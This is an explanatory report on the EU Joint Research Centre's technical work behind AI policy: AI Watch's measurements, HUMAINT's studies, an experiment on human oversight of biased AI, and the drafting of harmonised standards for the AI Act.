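# The Joint Research Centre at Ispra and its technical work behind EU AI policy

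## What is the Joint Research Centre, and which of its AI work is done at Ispra?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the in-house science department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Its staff run laboratories, build datasets and computer models, and write technical analysis for the Commission departments that draft and carry out EU law. They have worked on artificial intelligence since about 2018. They advised on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, while the institutions were negotiating it, and have continued to work on its technical side since it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The JRC's main site is at Ispra, in Lombardy, but much of the AI work is done in Seville.

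The Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2024) traces its origin to the 1957 Euratom Treaty, under which six European states agreed to develop nuclear energy together. The JRC now works in almost every field of EU policy. According to *JRC Essentials* (Bellan, Bodea-Mihai and colleagues, 2025), it has 2,700 staff, 70% of whom work in research. Its headquarters are in Brussels, and it has research facilities at Geel in Belgium, Karlsruhe in Germany, Petten in the Netherlands, Seville in Spain and Ispra in Italy. Eunews (2024) put its annual budget at around €730 million, of which about €600 million came from the Commission and the rest from third parties, such as companies that wanted to test products on the JRC's equipment.

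The JRC often describes its science as independent. *Germany and its collaboration with the European Commission's science and knowledge service* (2020), a JRC leaflet for German partners, calls the organisation "independent of national, commercial or stakeholder interests". That list does not include the Commission, and hardly could, since the JRC is one of the Commission's directorates-general, the equivalent of ministry departments. It answers to Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for startups, research and innovation, who writes in her foreword to *JRC Essentials* that the scientists "also support my political task as European Commissioner". The Commission's political guidelines shape the research programme, which had 25 portfolios in 2025, including "AI and data". The JRC also has a Board of Governors, with one member from each EU country and each associated country. Bellan and colleagues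 call it the JRC's main governing body, but the duties they list are mostly to assist and advise the Director-General.

The JRC resembles a government laboratory more than a university or an independent agency. It is not a regulator and cannot approve an AI system, order a company to withdraw one or impose a fine. Other parts of the Commission and national authorities hold those powers, and they can accept or reject the JRC's advice.

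### Ispra, from reactors to general research

Ispra is a town of about 5,000 people on the eastern shore of Lake Maggiore. Its research centre began under Italy's national nuclear energy committee, the Comitato Nazionale per l'Energia Nucleare. The Joint Research Centre dates the site to 1960, and Italy formally transferred it to the European Community on 1 March 1961. Its early research was mainly nuclear. From 1973 other work grew quickly, especially on safety and the environment, and in 1983 the centre shut down its ESSOR reactor after 16 years of experiments.

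Ispra is the Commission's third-largest site, after Brussels and Luxembourg. Its staff still do some nuclear work, on safeguards (checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons) and non-proliferation. The other fields the Joint Research Centre lists for the site are transport, space, security, migration, health, energy, climate and innovation. It doesn't list AI separately, although staff at Ispra test a self-driving delivery robot as part of their mobility research.

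### Where the AI work sits

The JRC's AI work began well before the EU had an AI law. In 2018 the Commission's first Coordinated Plan on AI provided for AI Watch, a service to monitor AI in Europe, which the JRC developed with DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department. The same year the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies started HUMAINT, a research project on how algorithms affect people and society. According to the AI Watch timeline, the JRC published a proposed working definition of AI in 2020, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The JRC's *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) divides the work into three periods. From 2018 to 2020 JRC scientists helped to supply a common vocabulary. From 2021 to 2023 they worked on concepts and requirements for the Act, including the meaning of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI", at some critical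 stages of the negotiations. Since 2024 they have focused mainly on making compliance workable. All of this is the JRC's own account, and it had good reason to present its contribution favourably.

The JRC's AI work is harder to sort by site than by date. The best clue is the contact address near the front of many JRC reports, but it only shows where one responsible person works, not where every author worked.

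Ispra appears to have contributed to AI Watch's work on standards. The Joint Research Centre's (2021) survey of AI standardisation for AI Watch lists Stefano Nativi, at Via E. Fermi in Ispra, as its contact. Soon after AI Watch began, StandICT.eu, a project that tracks technical standards, sent people to Ispra to agree on long-term cooperation with AI Watch, including a shared mapping of AI standards. These facts don't show that the rest of AI Watch was an Ispra project, or where the later standards work took place. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) also covers AI standardisation, but Nativi is not one of its eight authors.

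HUMAINT is based in Seville, as are the JRC scientists who edited a set of six studies on general-purpose AI models in 2025. This makes Seville the main site for research on people and algorithms and for work on the most capable models. Cybersecurity is harder to place because the catalogue entry for the Joint Research Centre's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) lists no site. Only a fairly small part of the JRC's AI work can therefore be traced to Ispra, less than the size of the campus might suggest.

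Seville also houses the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which the Commission launched in April 2023 and the JRC hosts in cooperation with DG CONNECT. The Law Society Gazette's *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* (2022) reported that further staff were planned for Brussels and Ispra. ECAT gives the Commission technical expertise for enforcing a different law, the Digital Services Act, against very large online platforms and search engines (Sundorph and Pena Fernandez, 2024). AI Watch's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)* defines these as services that reach more than 10% of the EU population, or roughly 45 million people.

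### The AI Act in outline

Most of the JRC's recent AI work concerns one of two parts of the AI Act. One part regulates AI systems, the finished products and services that people use. The other regulates the general-purpose models that developers use to build many of those systems.

The Joint Research Centre's October 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, describes how the rules for AI systems get stricter as the possible harm grows. Most systems pose little or no risk. Some carry transparency duties, for example because they interact with people or could deceive them. A few practices are illegal, and in 2026 legislators also banned using AI to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

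Between the transparency duties and the bans come high-risk AI systems, those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A system can enter this category by two routes:

- It is a safety component of a product, and EU product law already requires a third party to assess that product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows this route by spelling out that a safety component must have the intended purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. A feature that merely adds convenience or improves performance does not count.
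- Its use is on a list in the Act's Annex III. The examples in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A provider (the company that puts the system on the market) may still conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk of harm, but it has to document that assessment, and national authorities can ask to see it.

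The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, log its operation and document how it works. The provider must also give users enough information, make human oversight possible, and ensure suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before the system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check against all these requirements. The Act states them in general terms and leaves the engineering detail to technical standards, which the European standards bodies have been slow to finish.

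Those delays are one reason the high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The 2026 regulation, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

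The duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models came sooner, in August 2025. A GPAI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. A familiar example is the large language model behind a chatbot, where the chatbot is the system and the model is a component of it. The distinction between model and system affects who has to do what under the Act. The cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, for instance, applies to the whole system, so a provider may be able to make up for a weakness in the model with safeguards elsewhere.

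Some GPAI models are subject to extra rules because they pose "systemic risk". In the definitions reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a systemic risk is one specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" and large enough to have a significant impact on the EU market. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...". This comparison shifts whenever a developer releases a stronger model, so a fixed list of abilities would not work. Somebody has to decide which capabilities count, how to measure them and how close a model must be to the most advanced ones, and the JRC's scientists help with this.

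The AI Office makes the decisions. It is part of the Commission, not a separate agency, and any reference to it in the Act is a reference to the Commission. The AI Office, which has enforcement powers, and the JRC, which has a research staff, therefore belong to the same institution. The Commission alone supervises GPAI models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives the AI Office a larger share than before. The office now supervises many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model, with some exceptions where a sector has its own supervisor. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, starting from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires of them. ECAT helps to enforce that law, so the two areas of JRC support now overlap.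 The legislators added that the Commission should give the AI Office enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise.

### What a JRC document commits the Commission to

The Commission states its official position in the guidelines and formal requests it adopts. Most JRC publications have a weaker status, and how much weaker depends on who wrote them. Because publications on this subject tend to carry an EU logo, readers can easily mistake a scientist's suggestion for official policy.

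The JRC's own staff write its reports. The standard disclaimer, as printed in *JRC Essentials*, states that the contents "do not necessarily reflect the position or opinion of the European Commission" and disclaims responsibility for any use of the publication. A company can therefore treat a JRC report as informed technical opinion, but it designs its compliance around one at its own risk.

The arrangement also lets the scientists publish findings that can be uncomfortable for the Commission. The 2023 cybersecurity report examined the AI Act while it was still the Commission's proposal, and concluded that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies might be unable to meet the cybersecurity requirement at all. The report did not oblige the Commission to agree or to change anything.

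For an external study, the JRC recruits outside experts and publishes what they write, and the conclusions belong to those experts. The six studies of 2025 are of this type. AI Watch's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) describes a pool of experts from around the world that the JRC coordinated between September 2024 and June 2025, in close collaboration with the AI Office. The catalogue can make an external study look like the JRC's own work. For one study, by Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, it lists the outside experts in a single column with David Fernández Llorca and Emilia Gómez of the JRC. The study proposes a way to score models for high-impact capabilities and leaves the enforcement authority to choose the threshold, based on legal, policy and risk considerations. The JRC says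 that the experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines for GPAI providers, which does not mean that the Commission adopted their proposals.

Officials also write for academic journals. For example, staff of the AI Office and the JRC co-wrote a paper in *Science* on proportionality in AI risk evaluations, which AI Watch's *Transparency & oversight* lists among the JRC's work. When officials sign a paper in a personal capacity, the employer listed under the title has not endorsed their views. Such a paper can still be good evidence of how the people close to enforcement think about a problem, but a provider could not cite it to the AI Office as a statement of what the law requires.

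## What did AI Watch measure, and what has HUMAINT learned about people and AI?

When the Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018, estimates of AI investment in Europe differed widely, and researchers knew little about how public authorities used the technology. The JRC ran AI Watch from December 2018 to 2022 to fill such gaps. HUMAINT studies how AI affects the people who use it, which market statistics can't show.

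### What AI Watch tracked

The idea of an AI observatory came from officials at DG CONNECT, according to Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues (2020), in *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report*. The JRC's Digital Economy Unit took charge of building it, and a steering group of national representatives gave advice and helped to check information about their countries. The team spent much of the first year working out how to measure things. Four strands mattered most:

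- **Research and industry.** Analysts built a database of companies, universities, research institutes and public authorities that were active in AI anywhere in the world between 2009 and 2018. They used it to compare countries by specialisation, patents and collaboration.
- **National strategies.** Governments supplied and checked details of their plans. The JRC sorted the measures into five areas: human capital, moving research from the lab to the market, networking, regulation and infrastructure.
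- **Investment.** Economists estimated how much the public and private sectors spent on AI in each country.
- **Public services.** Researchers collected examples of AI in government, with 230 in the first round.

The team also recorded AI systems' benchmark scores on a website called the AIcollaboratory, looked for ways to calculate Europe's share of the robotics market and, from 2020, followed the work of standards bodies. In 2019 it agreed with the Lombardy region, where Ispra lies, to recruit a panel of local employers, researchers, workers and public bodies. The aim was to see regional effects that don't show up in national averages.

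### A definition for counting, and a definition for the law

Counting AI companies requires a definition of AI. For *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) at the JRC in Seville read 55 documents dating from 1955 to 2019, of which 29 came from policy bodies and other institutions, 23 from research and three from market analysts. They found most of the definitions too vague to use for measurement. The common elements were perceiving an environment, processing information, making decisions and achieving set goals.

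AI Watch started from the definition by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which describes systems that humans design and give a complex goal. To make the definition usable, it added a taxonomy and keywords. The taxonomy has five core domains (reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception) and three cross-cutting ones (integration and interaction, services, and ethics and philosophy). Analysts then searched texts for the keywords to find organisations and activities connected with AI.

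The AI Act's definition serves a different purpose, which is to determine whether a product falls under the law. Fox Rothschild's *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists its elements. An AI system is machine-based, operates with some autonomy and may adapt after deployment. It infers from its input how to produce outputs, in pursuit of objectives that can be explicit or implicit in its behaviour. Most of this wording matches the definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in November 2023. *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs.

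The two approaches can give different answers. An institute for AI ethics belongs in AI Watch's landscape even though it may never build an AI system. A company whose website is full of AI keywords could appear in the same search even if its product does not perform inference. The legal definition covers a very broad range of hardware. The *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) count even biological systems as machine-based if they provide computational capacity.

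The JRC kept its own definition of AI after the Commission had proposed a legal one. The JRC's October 2021 report, *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, incorporated the legal text but argued that analysts still needed a working definition to mark the boundaries of the AI landscape. That seems right, though the Commission could have organised the work better. The EU funded three AI taxonomy projects, one of them with the JRC, without coordinating them, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find*.

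### How much was the EU investing?

The EU wanted public and private AI investment to reach €20 billion a year by 2030, so the Commission needed a way to measure progress. National accounts have no line for AI. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch: Estimating AI Investments in the European Union*, therefore worked from the top down. First they collected each country's total spending on ten items, such as software, research and the pay of computing specialists. Then they multiplied each total by an estimate of AI's share of it:

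| Spending | Share that the analysts counted as AI | Value in the high scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, software and telecoms equipment | AI patents as a share of all computing and telecoms patents worldwide | 1.31% |
| Corporate training, branding, design and organisational capital | AI patents as a share of all patents worldwide | 0.2% |
| Pay of computing specialists | AI specialists as a share of a country's computing specialists, estimated from graduate numbers | 1.05% on average |
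| Pay of academic teachers | AI programmes as a share of a country's university programmes | 2.70% on average |
| Research and development | Average of AI's share of a country's patents and its share of scientific publications | 1.36% on average for patents |

The high scenario put AI investment in hardware, software and telecoms equipment at about €4.6 billion in 2020. At a share of 1.31%, that implies the EU spent roughly €350 billion on these items in total. The low scenario used patents and publications from 2000 to 2018, and the high one used only those from 2010 to 2018, when AI's share was larger.

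Evas and colleagues estimated that the EU invested a total of between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in AI in 2020. That was 64–80% of the target, and 71–94% more than in 2018. Growth slowed from 43–51% in 2019 to 20–28% in 2020, probably because of the pandemic. Private investors supplied about two thirds of the money. The US spent about twice as much as the EU, €21.2 billion against €10.7 billion, in the categories for which the economists had comparable US data. These excluded the pay of AI specialists and academic teachers.

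The second step is the method's weak point, because a share of patents reflects what inventors are working on, which may be quite different from what banks or hospitals are buying. The patent data also stopped in 2018, so they missed any later shift towards AI. Where a country's share was zero, it was usually because data were missing. Ireland came third in the EU, with just over €2 billion, but multinationals that move assets and sales proceeds to their Irish subsidiaries inflate its figures.

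Later revisions show how much the estimates depended on the method. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch: 2020 EU AI investments* put investment in 2019 at €7.9–9 billion. The 2022 edition implies about €10.6–12.5 billion for the same year, roughly a third more, and a new way of estimating research spending may explain part of the difference. In September 2025 the OECD and the Commission published a new method, again with two steps. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* puts investment in 2023 at about €257 billion, nearly 13 times the target and 16 times the JRC's upper estimate for 2020. AI spending did accelerate after 2019, but a sixteenfold rise in three years is hard to believe. Much of the increase probably comes from different data and assumptions, so joining the two series into one growth curve would be misleading.

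AI Watch promised an "independent assessment" of AI's impacts, but three of the six people who wrote the 2022 investment report worked at DG CONNECT, the department responsible for the policy whose progress they were measuring. The six published their method in detail, so readers can at least check the assumptions.

### AI in government, and the end of AI Watch

The survey of public services is easier to trace to Ispra than most of AI Watch's work. The contact for *European Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector* (Tangi, van Noordt and colleagues, 2022) is at the Ispra site, although the five authors included a DG CONNECT official and two people from outside the Commission. The team collected 686 cases up to December 2021, from all 27 member states and some other European countries. A second researcher checked each case before it entered the database.

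About a third of the systems were in daily use, and many of the rest were still pilots or in development. Most helped authorities provide services or deal with the public. Only a few supported formal decisions about people's rights or benefits, the use that worries critics most.

The team relied mainly on news articles, however, and an authority is more likely to publicise a chatbot than a system that flags people for investigation. The inventory is good evidence that European governments were using AI for many purposes, but not of what proportion of them used it. The increase from 230 cases to 686 partly reflects two more years of searching.

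AI Watch stopped operating in 2022. Its dashboards are still online, but their data date from 2020 at the latest, according to the European Commission's *AI Watch* page. The JRC now directs readers to AI Watch's successor, the Scientific AI Hub, which presents all of the centre's AI research. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU's monitoring of AI investment had not been systematic. The Commission has since announced a European AI Observatory, which is to resume the monitoring and use the new investment method as one of its main sources.

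### HUMAINT's early studies

HUMAINT was supposed to last three years. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT* announced that Gómez, a researcher with ties to the university, would run it from the JRC's site in Seville. The first workshop took place at the university in Barcelona on 5 and 6 March 2018. Specialists in cognitive science, machine learning, economics and human-computer interaction met there to plan the research and decide how to work together, according to the university's *HUMAINT, project led by Emilia Gómez at the JRC*.

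In one early project, researchers studied which jobs AI was likely to change. As Desruelle and colleagues describe it, the method has three layers, with cognitive abilities connecting the tasks that make up an occupation to AI benchmarks. The researchers took the tasks from two worker surveys and a database of occupations, and worked out which abilities each task requires and which abilities each benchmark tests. The version that Songül Tolan and colleagues published in 2021 uses 14 abilities, which JRC scientists later reused in their work on general-purpose models.

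The middle layer lets researchers assess a task even if no benchmark resembles it. It also lets them see which part of a job is most exposed, which a simple forecast of whether a machine will take over the job would not show. But the method uses the amount of research on a benchmark to approximate future progress, and scientists can work hard on a problem for years without solving it, or solve it suddenly. Research activity around 2020 is also a poor guide to what models can do in 2026.

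Another project compared machine-learning models with a structured assessment by professionals for predicting reoffending in Catalonia's juvenile justice system. In *Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (2019), Tolan, Gómez and two colleagues examined how accurate each method was and whether it treated different groups equally. They then tried to distinguish unfairness that came from the data from unfairness that came from the model. The study covers one region and one assessment method, but the team published its code so that others could repeat the analysis elsewhere.

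HUMAINT's researchers also observed children with social robots and studied how music recommendations affect what people listen to. The project has since become an established JRC team. The European Commission's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)* lists the team's subjects, which include conversational systems, facial processing, automated driving, and the long-term effects of algorithms on children and mental health.

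### Do human overseers correct a biased AI?

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports the JRC's most direct test of an assumption behind the AI Act. A different team, the JRC's EU Policy Lab in Brussels, ran the test with support from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency. Two of the five authors, Vasiliki Charisi and Marina Escobar-Planas, had also been members of HUMAINT.

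For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants for jobs and loans. The participants added up numbers for five minutes to show how well they would work. To show whether they would repay a loan, they received a small sum that tripled in value and chose how much to return. The researchers then trained models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and the "fair" ones did not. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

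In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. Participants earned more if they picked applicants who performed well. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

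Participants who received the warning followed the generic model no less than others followed the fair one. Participants didn't follow either model very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice.

Even so, the advice changed who got the job or the loan. Participants without AI tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair model showed no such tendency, and those advised by the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not remove bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups, so the AI neither suppressed nor strengthened personal bias.

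The participants ignored much of the AI's advice, but their decisions still reflected some of its bias, along with their own. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

The experiment has several limits. The task was artificial, the stakes were a few euros, and some participants objected to the choice of applicant characteristics and the way the AI presented its advice. The researchers trained their models on a small dataset and did not check them on separate test data. They paid participants only for picking good performers, not for being fair. The biggest limit is that no group let the AI decide alone, so the study shows that discrimination persisted under human oversight but not how much of it the humans removed. They may have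 removed a good deal, since they followed the generic model so loosely.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect fundamental rights. The experiment is a good reason not to treat a human signature as proof that a decision was fair, but it is no reason to abandon oversight. The Act has other safeguards, including a duty on providers to examine their data for bias, and in this experiment removing gender from the inputs did more for both women and men than warning the model's users. In the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) conclude that Article 14 needs more practical detail. They recommend guidance on overrides, a way for users to justify them, and regular checks on the decisions that people and AI reach together.

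Other researchers go further in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, arguing that the law should require evidence that oversight works. They concede that it sometimes does, as when child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's mistakes. But in their own experiment, people failed to learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the 2026 amendments delayed the oversight duty but left its content unchanged.

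## How does the JRC help turn the AI Act's requirements into technical standards?

Harmonised standards supply the detail for the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. JRC scientists advise on what the standards should contain and have helped the Commission check the drafts.

### From legal requirement to standard

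EU product law has worked this way since 1985, with legislators setting the essential requirements and standards bodies supplying the engineering. For the AI Act, the process has five steps:

1. The Commission issues a formal request. It first did so in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and it issued an amended version in 2025. The request covers ten areas: risk management, data quality and governance, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
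2. Experts write the standards in JTC 21, a joint committee that two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. The experts join through their national standards bodies and work by consensus. They can adopt an international standard whole if it fits the Act, and outsiders can comment on drafts during a public enquiry.
3. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and the request.
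4. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A system that conforms to the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains in its online guidance that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the system does not comply.

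Providers can ignore the standards, but then they have to prove compliance another way. The European Parliament and member states can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may respond by restricting or withdrawing the citation.

JRC scientists contribute mainly by analysing existing standards before the drafting and by helping the Commission check the results. They also used to help DG CONNECT monitor JTC 21, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. By then, all seven of the Commission's registered observers came from DG CONNECT, although a few JRC staff still had access to the committee's files.

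In February 2025 about a dozen officials from DG CONNECT and the JRC reviewed all the draft standards. They found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The AI Office will do the final assessment and can ask the JRC for help. It will use the same checklist as in 2025, whose criteria include wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others can reproduce.

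### What existing standards cover

The JRC's first step was a 2021 survey by Stefano Nativi and Sarah De Nigris for the European Commission's AI Watch. They mapped the standards work under way at European and international bodies onto the requirements of the proposed Act. Such a map shows which topics have a standard, but to tell whether a company that follows the standard would satisfy the law, someone has to compare the two texts closely.

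In January 2023, ten scientists at the European Commission's JRC published a review of eight documents from IEEE, an international association of engineers. The review gives a contact address in Seville. The scientists compared the documents, which IEEE supplied and many of which were still in draft, with the proposed AI Act and with similar work at ISO and IEC, two other international standards bodies. They concluded that some of the documents could fill important gaps that earlier analyses had identified.

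One draft, P7003, dealt with algorithmic bias. The reviewers recommended finding a way to use it in Europe, partly because the ISO/IEC equivalent was considerably less advanced. Another draft, P7001, explained how to record a system's decisions and internal events so that experts could investigate an incident. It also defined several levels of transparency for the people who operate a system. The reviewers favoured the basic levels because the Commission had asked for well-established methods, and the highest levels called for explanations of a system's decisions that might require experimental ones.

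The reviewers also liked IEEE 7000, a process for turning ethical values into product requirements that engineers can trace through the design. They found it more prescriptive and more focused on the product than the other international standards they examined. But it covered only the early design stages, whereas the Act also requires providers to manage risks during development and after sale.

In May 2023 Soler Garrido and colleagues compared the standards that JTC 21 was considering with the Act's requirements. They found that the international standards already covered those requirements in part. JTC 21 planned to fill many of the remaining gaps with new European standards, and they suggested additions to the scope of these and other documents to draw on.

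Filling the gaps took much longer than planning to fill them. By October 2024, when the Joint Research Centre published its brief on harmonised standards, the drafting was behind schedule. JTC 21's members had found it hard to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. This time the JRC worked from the final Act and the Commission's request to describe the standards that the law needed. It listed six qualities. Standards should:

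- address risks to individuals;
- cover AI products throughout their life, as well as the organisations that use them;
- set clear requirements, since a document that contains only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity;
- apply across sectors as far as possible;
- keep up with current AI, including high-risk systems built on general-purpose models;
- fit together.

Standards are difficult to make both precise and widely applicable. A minimum accuracy that suits a system for marking exams could be far too low for one that assists in surgery. The JRC therefore proposes standardising how a provider makes and justifies its choices. For accuracy, the provider would choose a metric and a threshold and show that both suit the system's purpose. For record keeping, a standard could prescribe a minimum set of data, such as timestamps, software versions and users' actions, along with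 criteria for deciding what else to log. Human oversight would need tests of whether it reduces risk, with real people taking part where necessary. The JRC's own experiment on recruiters and bankers supports the case for such tests.

The JRC called the 2023 gap analysis "independent", but three of its eight authors, Tatjana Evas, Antoine-Alexandre André and Salvatore Scalzo, appear in the IEEE review's acknowledgements as DG CONNECT officials. Evas and André also co-wrote the 2024 brief with Thierry Boulangé, another DG CONNECT official named in those acknowledgements. Both publications are better described as joint work by the Commission's scientists and the department responsible for the Act. The department's involvement probably made them more useful to JTC 21, whose members needed to know what the Commission would accept.

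### Risk to whom?

The JRC's most important criticism of the international standards from ISO and IEC is that they tend to treat risk as a threat to the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose that software for sorting job applications, a high-risk use under the Act, wrongly rejects many qualified applicants over 50. The employer still fills every post from the many other candidates. If it considers only its own objectives, it may see nothing worse than a small chance of a lawsuit or bad publicity. But the rejected applicants have lost a fair chance of a job whether or not anyone sues, and the Act requires the software's provider to treat that loss as a risk in its own right.

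Under the kind of standard the JRC describes, the provider would have to identify this risk along with the other foreseeable ones. It would then choose a remedy, perhaps training the software on more representative data, test whether the remedy worked using a suitable metric and threshold, and document the evidence. The standard would specify the process, the outcome to achieve and the criteria for testing, but leave the choice of remedy to the provider.

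The Commission reached a similar view of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that this is because ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation. The JRC had made the same criticism of international standards by October 2024, although that doesn't prove that its analysis led to the ruling.

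JTC 21 has since written its own draft on risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) takes part in the committee's work, and its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) says the draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. The draft also contains methods for deciding whether a provider's measures reduce risk to an "acceptable level".

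### Robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes the last two by intent. Robustness protects against accidental problems, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine whose images differ from those the model learned from. Cybersecurity protects against deliberate attacks, as when somebody changes a few pixels so that the model misreads an image. Machine-learning researchers call resistance to such an attack "adversarial robustness", so a paper on robustness may be about what the Act calls cybersecurity.

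The Joint Research Centre's 2023 report on cybersecurity offers four guiding principles:

- The requirement applies to the AI system as a whole.
- The provider should assess security risks in light of the system's design.
- Security work should continue over time and combine established cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI.
- Methods for securing AI models have limits.

The first principle follows the Act's wording and also makes practical sense. A model receives data from sensors, databases or users, and other software may process its output before anyone acts on it. Attackers can exploit any of these points, and providers can add defences there. If altered files can easily cause errors in a model that reads documents, the provider could accept files only from verified users, screen them before they reach the model and have a person confirm unusual results. Complex models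 can't resist every attack, so a requirement that applied only to the model could rule out systems that are secure enough in use.

Nolte and colleagues agree that the duty falls on the system, but they interpret it more strictly. They analysed the adopted Act, whereas the JRC analysed the Commission's proposal. Article 15 refers to technical solutions for training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model itself, "where appropriate". From this they infer that a provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results.

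This qualifies the JRC's first principle. A good input filter could make up for a weak model, but the provider would still have to test the model. Combining the results is harder because components affect one another, and two that pass their own tests may fail together. A standard would therefore also need tests of the complete system.

On Nolte and colleagues' reading, the JRC's warning that some systems might be unable to comply also looks less severe. The Act requires security appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and it allows some remaining risk. The warning still applies to any system whose remaining risk is too high, but the Act sets no numerical limit.

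Nolte and colleagues raise several other questions that standards will have to settle. The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attacks, which suggests a stricter duty for robustness. It also requires "consistent" performance throughout a system's lifecycle without defining either term.

Measuring robustness is also a problem. Researchers often compare a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data, and count a smaller drop as better. By that measure, a model that is right 60% of the time on both would beat one that falls from 98% to 93%. A standard therefore has to set requirements for accuracy and robustness together, and the choice of accuracy metric can change the result. In its 2024 brief, the JRC leaves the choice of robustness measures largely to providers, but asks for criteria to guide them and for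 suitable test conditions.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Deciding the "acceptable level" of risk to people's rights is partly a political matter. Engineers can measure how often recruitment software wrongly rejects women and men, but they have no scientific way to decide how large a difference society should accept. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the Act borrows its method from product safety law but, unlike other product safety laws, also aims to protect fundamental rights. Critics object that this approach lets private standards bodies make choices that belong to legislators and courts.

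Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, identified 143 participants in JTC 21 and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies. Academics made up 16% and civil society 9%. In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions. The Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and the group argued that writing them should therefore be as open as lawmaking. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes to the public and improve the balance of interests.

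In its reply, the European Commission stressed that it writes the request that starts the process and can refuse to cite the resulting standard. It argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the public's right to see finished standards does not extend to drafts or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The Commission said that the work needs industry's expertise, but that other groups have real influence. For example, an association of small businesses leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management. The EU also helps fund consumer, environmental and trade union organisations that take part in standardisation.

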